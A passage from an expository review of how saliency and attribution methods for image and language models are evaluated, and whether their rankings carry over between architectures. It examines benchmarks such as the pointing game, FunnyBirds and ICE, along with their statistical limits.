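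Measuring every map in bits does solve some problems. Zero bits has a fixed meaning, so a researcher can compare two photographs without first stretching both maps to the range from 0 to 1. Rescaling a unit's activations doesn't change the result if the noise matches that unit's mean and variance. And because the bound can only overstate the information, a position with a bound near zero passes almost none while the noise is on. However, *Restricting the Flow* cautions that the network might still use that area when there is no noise.

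The map also depends on β, the noise and the layer. A smaller β lets more bits through, and the noise plays the same role as a reference value. *Restricting the Flow* recommends a layer that still holds local information, because the method measures bits at positions in the layer, and in a late layer each position mixes information from much of the photograph. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applies the same idea after a chosen layer of a language model and adds up the scores for each token, so the map can change with the layer.

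Bits also don't help compare this method with Grad-CAM, whose scores aren't in bits, so researchers use the tests described above. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) introduced a version that produces pixel-level maps and tested it with ROAR on small images. Grad-CAM did slightly better. The researchers suspected that its smoother maps were the reason. After they smoothed their own maps, the two methods performed about equally.

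### Information in text explanations

An explanation can also be text, which can't be tested by removing pixels. In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) use mutual information to put two kinds of text explanation on a common scale. Rationales are the input words that matter most, while natural-language explanations are free text. They define relevance as the mutual information between the input and the explanation, and informativeness as the mutual information between the label and the explanation.

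The data consist of pairs of sentences with a label saying whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. People highlighted the rationales, and ChatGPT wrote the free-text explanations. An embedding model first turns each text into a vector. To estimate relevance, a small model then predicts which explanation in a batch of N matches each input. The estimate is log N minus the model's loss, a lower bound that can't exceed log N. Informativeness is measured as usable information, using a model trained to predict the label.

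The results depended heavily on the embedding. The relevance was 3.41 nats for rationales and 2.88 for free text with OpenAI's embedding, but 0.06 and 0.00 with RoBERTa's (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A rationale consists of words copied from the input, so its true relevance can't be close to zero. The low values must come from the embedding or the estimator.

The check on informativeness is even clearer. ChatGPT received the correct label in its prompt and had to continue the sentence with a reason, so its explanations should reveal much of the label. With three equally common labels, the maximum informativeness is log 3, or 1.10 nats, but the estimates were 0.03 with RoBERTa's embedding and −0.002 with OpenAI's. The negative value is an estimation error, because usable information can't be negative if the predictor can ignore the text. Even accurate estimates would not have tested faithfulness,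 because these explanations justify the dataset's labels rather than any particular network's predictions.

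## Do rankings of explanation methods carry over between architectures?

Researchers have mostly ranked explanation methods on convolutional networks such as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but many newer image classifiers are transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana et al., 2026) tested whether the rankings carry over and concluded that they do, but only weakly. However, the paper's tables show that two closely related networks cause much of the disagreement, and some of the ranking reversals may come from the tests rather than the methods.

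### Thirteen methods on eight networks

The benchmark covers one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven transformers and hybrids. The seven differ mainly in attention, the step in which each part of the image gathers information from other parts. In ViT-B/16, the standard design, every patch attends to every other patch. Swin-B limits attention to small windows, PVT-v2 attends to a shrunken version of the image, and MaxViT-S combines local blocks with a sparse grid across the whole image. MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolutions. EfficientViT-B1 and B2, two sizes of the same model, use linear attention, which omits the usual softmax and takes less computation.

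Six of the 13 methods use gradients, two are class activation maps (Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++), two use attention and three perturb the input. Nishankar and colleagues ran them on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. They computed each map for the class that the network predicted, then took the absolute value of all scores and rescaled every map to the range from 0 to 1.

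Two tests measured how well the maps locate the object. The pointing game counts how often a map's highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The outline test calculates the share of a map's total score that falls inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores about 0.61 in the pointing game and 0.18 in the outline test.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | Grad-CAM++, box | SmoothGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
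|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

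In the pointing game, Grad-CAM tied for first place on ResNet-50 but came last on EfficientViT-B2, below a random map. Grad-CAM++ ranked near the top on ResNet-50 and last on ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture, had the best average rank.

The average rank correlation between pairs of networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Recalculating this average from the pointing-game scores of the 11 methods that run on every network also gives 0.35. Without the two EfficientViT networks, the average rises to 0.63. In the outline test, which covers only six methods, leaving out EfficientViT raises the average from 0.37 to 0.79. Rankings therefore carry over fairly well among the other six networks, and much of the disagreement comes from linear attention or something else that the EfficientViT networks share.

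### Large boxes and noisy scores

The boxes in the pointing game cover 59% of the picture on average, and most are near the centre. Almost any compact map with its peak near the centre therefore scores close to 1, even if it doesn't follow the object, which Nishankar and colleagues call saturation. In the outline test, Grad-CAM's perfect scores on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2 fall to between 0.51 and 0.60. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies, matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

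Nishankar and colleagues prefer the outline test for this reason. It is more demanding, but it puts Grad-CAM at a disadvantage. On most of these networks, Grad-CAM's map is a 7 × 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels and can't follow the edge of a wing. Both tests assume that the network relies on the object and not its surroundings.

The pointing-game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and the two EfficientViT networks may come from only 50 photographs. Of the 44 scores for the 11 shared methods, 43 are multiples of 0.02. With 50 photographs every score would be, but with 1,000 only about half would. If so, differences of a few hundredths mean little, though Grad-CAM's drop from 0.98 to 0.55 is far too large to be chance.

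Faithfulness correlation, one of the benchmark's two faithfulness tests, did not distinguish between the methods. It alters random sets of 224 features and checks whether the sets with more attribution change the output more. The average scores ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no evidence of a difference between methods (p = 0.57).

The settings explain much of this. To save time, Nishankar and colleagues used 20 random sets per photograph instead of the default 100. With 20 sets, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard deviation of about 0.23. The scores for individual photographs had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25, so the test was measuring mostly noise and doesn't show that the methods are equally faithful. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

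The other faithfulness test, which removes pixels in steps of 448, separated the methods a little better, but not significantly after correction for multiple tests. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S. The benchmark's clearest reversals are therefore in which parts of the image the maps highlight, rather than in whether the highlighted pixels affected the output.

### Methods that some networks can't run

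Some methods have no rank on most networks because they cannot be computed there. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to trace how information reaches the class token, an extra unit that ViT-B/16 uses for its prediction. The other networks in the benchmark have no class token. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, has published rules only for standard softmax attention. Nishankar and colleagues did not substitute generic rules, so both methods have scores only for ViT-B/16. Every network had components that the standard LRP software they tried rejected.

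Researchers can write new rules for each architecture. *MambaLIFT* (2026) does this for VMamba, an image network with state-space layers, and reports higher faithfulness than the other methods it tested on both versions of the network. But LRP with different rules is not quite the same method. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) uses different LRP rules for convolutional networks and transformers, and warns that these changes bias the scores. A change in LRP's rank between the two architectures may therefore be due to the rules.

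Even methods that run on every architecture require the user to make choices. Grad-CAM requires choosing a layer, and the layer chosen in a transformer may have no obvious equivalent in a convolutional network. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM's maps for ViT-B/16 changed after small changes to the input. The average was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another that differed in its software and choice of layer.

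### Earlier studies found more stable rankings

Klein and colleagues compared 17 methods using 20 measures. For photographs, they used two convolutional networks and one transformer. They found that rankings "typically generalize well" between architectures, except for LRP and methods based on class activation maps. These findings are closer to the 2026 results than the two studies' opposite conclusions suggest. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which are both based on class activation maps, also had the largest reversals in the 2026 results, and none of Klein and colleagues' networks for photographs used linear attention.

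Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed a test specifically for comparing networks. Ordinary deletion curves are unsuitable because they depend on how confident a network is. *EvalAttAI* (2023) deals with this by scaling each network's results so that random deletion always scores 1. Hesse and colleagues use ranks instead:

1. Divide the photograph into 16 equal patches.
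2. Delete one patch at a time and record how far the network's score for the correct class falls.
3. Add up the attribution in each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the drops and the attribution totals, and average it over all photographs.

Doubling all of a network's class scores doubles the drops but leaves their order unchanged, so the result stays the same.

Deleting a patch still produces a picture unlike those the network was trained on. Hesse and colleagues therefore first train each network for another 30 epochs with one random patch missing from half of the pictures, so that the training and test pictures are of the same kind. Because the patch is chosen at random, its position gives no information about the class. Each network can then be used to test all explanation methods, whereas ROAR trains new networks for each method.

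This extra training changed ResNet-50 only slightly. Its accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92%, and its probability for the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. But Grad-CAM, which had led Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline by 0.342 to 0.261, now trailed it by 0.236 to 0.255. The top-ranked method can therefore change on a single architecture when the test changes.

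Hesse and colleagues tested 23 methods in all. They describe the rankings as fairly stable across VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, although the best method still varied. A variant of Grad-CAM tended to lead on networks where scores were high, and Integrated Gradients on networks where they were low. Design choices had a clearer effect on the scores:

- Scores fell as ResNets became deeper, from 18 layers to 152, and most also fell in a wider ResNet-50.
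- Removing batch normalisation raised them, and removing the remaining bias terms usually raised them further.
- Explaining the final probability instead of the raw class score lowered them for almost every method.
- VGG-16 had higher scores than ResNet-50, and ViT-B/16 had lower ones.

Hesse and colleagues interpret higher scores as more correct attributions, but their test deletes one patch at a time, which suits networks that treat patches separately. BagNet-33, which processes small patches individually and combines the results, scored 0.797, about three times the score of the best method on ResNet-50. A deeper network may combine patches in ways that no map with one score per patch can express, so its low scores may not be due to the explanation method.

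In the study, removing the signs of the scores lowered Integrated Gradients' result on ResNet-50 from 0.196 to 0.111. Nishankar and colleagues removed the signs from every map in the 2026 benchmark, which may have affected their rankings.

### Birds with removable parts

A year earlier, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) avoided holes altogether in *FunnyBirds* by using computer-generated birds. They invented 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, for example, and the training pictures include birds with missing parts. They treated the drop in the network's class score when a part is removed as that part's true importance, then checked whether the explanation methods ranked the parts in the same order. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0.5 means no correlation.

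| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

(RISE hides random parts of the picture many times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high.)

A different method scores highest on each network. The evidence for a reversal is weaker than this suggests, because the four scores on ResNet-50 lie within 0.05 of each other, and retraining that network changed the score of Integrated Gradients by 0.022. RISE's lead on ViT-B/16 is more convincing. The true importances are also simplified, since they measure the effect of removing one part at a time. Nishankar and colleagues have not yet tested their larger set of networks on FunnyBirds but list this as a next step.

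### Why would a ranking change?

Suppose Grad-CAM marks the bird when it explains one network and the sky when it explains another. There are three possible reasons for its score to change:

- Grad-CAM may assume a structure that the second network lacks.
- The test may behave differently on the second network, for example because that network copes worse with missing patches.
- The second network may really use the sky to identify the bird.

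To tell these apart, we need to find out, without using the explanation method under test, what each network relies on. We could train both networks on images with missing patches, measure how much each patch matters to each network, and compare the results for the same images.

| Measured importance of the patches | Maps from the explanation method | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Similar in both networks | Different | The method doesn't suit one of the networks |
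| Similar in both networks | Similar, but with different test scores | The test behaves differently |
| Different | Different in the same way | The networks use different evidence |

The 2024 test by Hesse and colleagues and *FunnyBirds* both make the necessary measurements, but use them to score maps within each network and report no comparison of importances between networks. The 2026 benchmark has only partial controls.

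Those controls suggest that Grad-CAM doesn't suit EfficientViT. Occlusion, the sliding-patch method, peaked inside the object's box for 96% of photographs on EfficientViT-B1 and 88% on B2, compared with 95% on ResNet-50. The networks therefore seem to rely on the object even when Grad-CAM highlights other areas. Nishankar and colleagues found that activity in EfficientViT's last feature map was spread more evenly over the picture than in Swin-B's. They attribute this to linear attention, but proving it would require training two versions of a network that differ only in their attention.

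The case against Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 is stronger because plain Grad-CAM provides a control on the same network. The two methods differ only in how they weight the gradients, so where Grad-CAM++ does worse, the fault must lie in its formula. Grad-CAM++ divides by a combination of higher derivatives, which can come close to zero when every patch interacts with every other. In a test with 100 photographs, its median sensitivity to small input changes was 2.03 on ViT-B/16, compared with 0.24 for Grad-CAM. On Swin-B, where attention stays within windows, both had a median of 0.18. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 photographs.

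As another control, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares networks that plan vehicle routes and repeats the explanations after replacing the trained weights with random ones. Part of one architecture's attribution pattern remained, so the network can't have learned that part from the data. Deletion scores alone would not have revealed this, according to the study.

The 2026 benchmark doesn't include this control, and it has only one trained copy of each network. Its networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size could explain some of the differences. ResNet-50 is its only convolutional network, so the benchmark can't show whether a result holds for convolutional networks in general.

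### Evidence from language models

The closest comparison for language models, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), tests only two explanation methods, attention weights and gradients, on seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. It keeps the 20% of tokens that a method scores highest, deletes the rest and measures how much of the prediction survives. It then repeats this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the method beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

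Under deletion, the ranking of attention and gradients was fairly stable across models. Attention beat gradients in all seven models on short film reviews. On each of the other three tasks, gradients beat attention in one model. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, that model was Llama 3.1, where gradients scored 97.2% and attention 85.2%.

Changing the test could have a larger effect than changing the model, and could even reverse the ranking of two methods within the same model. On the same sentence task, attention and gradients had similar win rates in Llama 3.2 (86.4% and 83.7%) when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the unwanted tokens. When they replaced those tokens with words from other examples, attention fell to 42.6% while gradients barely changed, at 83.4%. Rewording the prompt also reversed the order in GPT-2. With one prompt for film reviews, attention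 beat gradients by 72.7% to 62.0%, but with a shorter prompt it lost by 43.4% to 55.2%.

*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) adds that a method's preference for certain words or positions can depend on the random seed as well as the type of model, so comparing one trained copy of each architecture can't separate the two effects. Some scores also favour particular methods. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that one pair of tests compares methods unfairly when the methods' average attribution scores differ, and corrects this by making every method keep the same expected amount of the input.

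Researchers disagree about whether to train models on altered inputs before testing them, as Hesse and colleagues do. Basu and Chakraborty prefer to leave the model unchanged because they want to know whether an explanation is faithful to the model people use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by contrast, counts a test as valid only if the model's training covered the same kinds of alteration. The extra training makes comparisons between architectures fairer because every model is then used to the test inputs. Its drawback for checking a deployed model is that the model being tested is no longer quite the same one.
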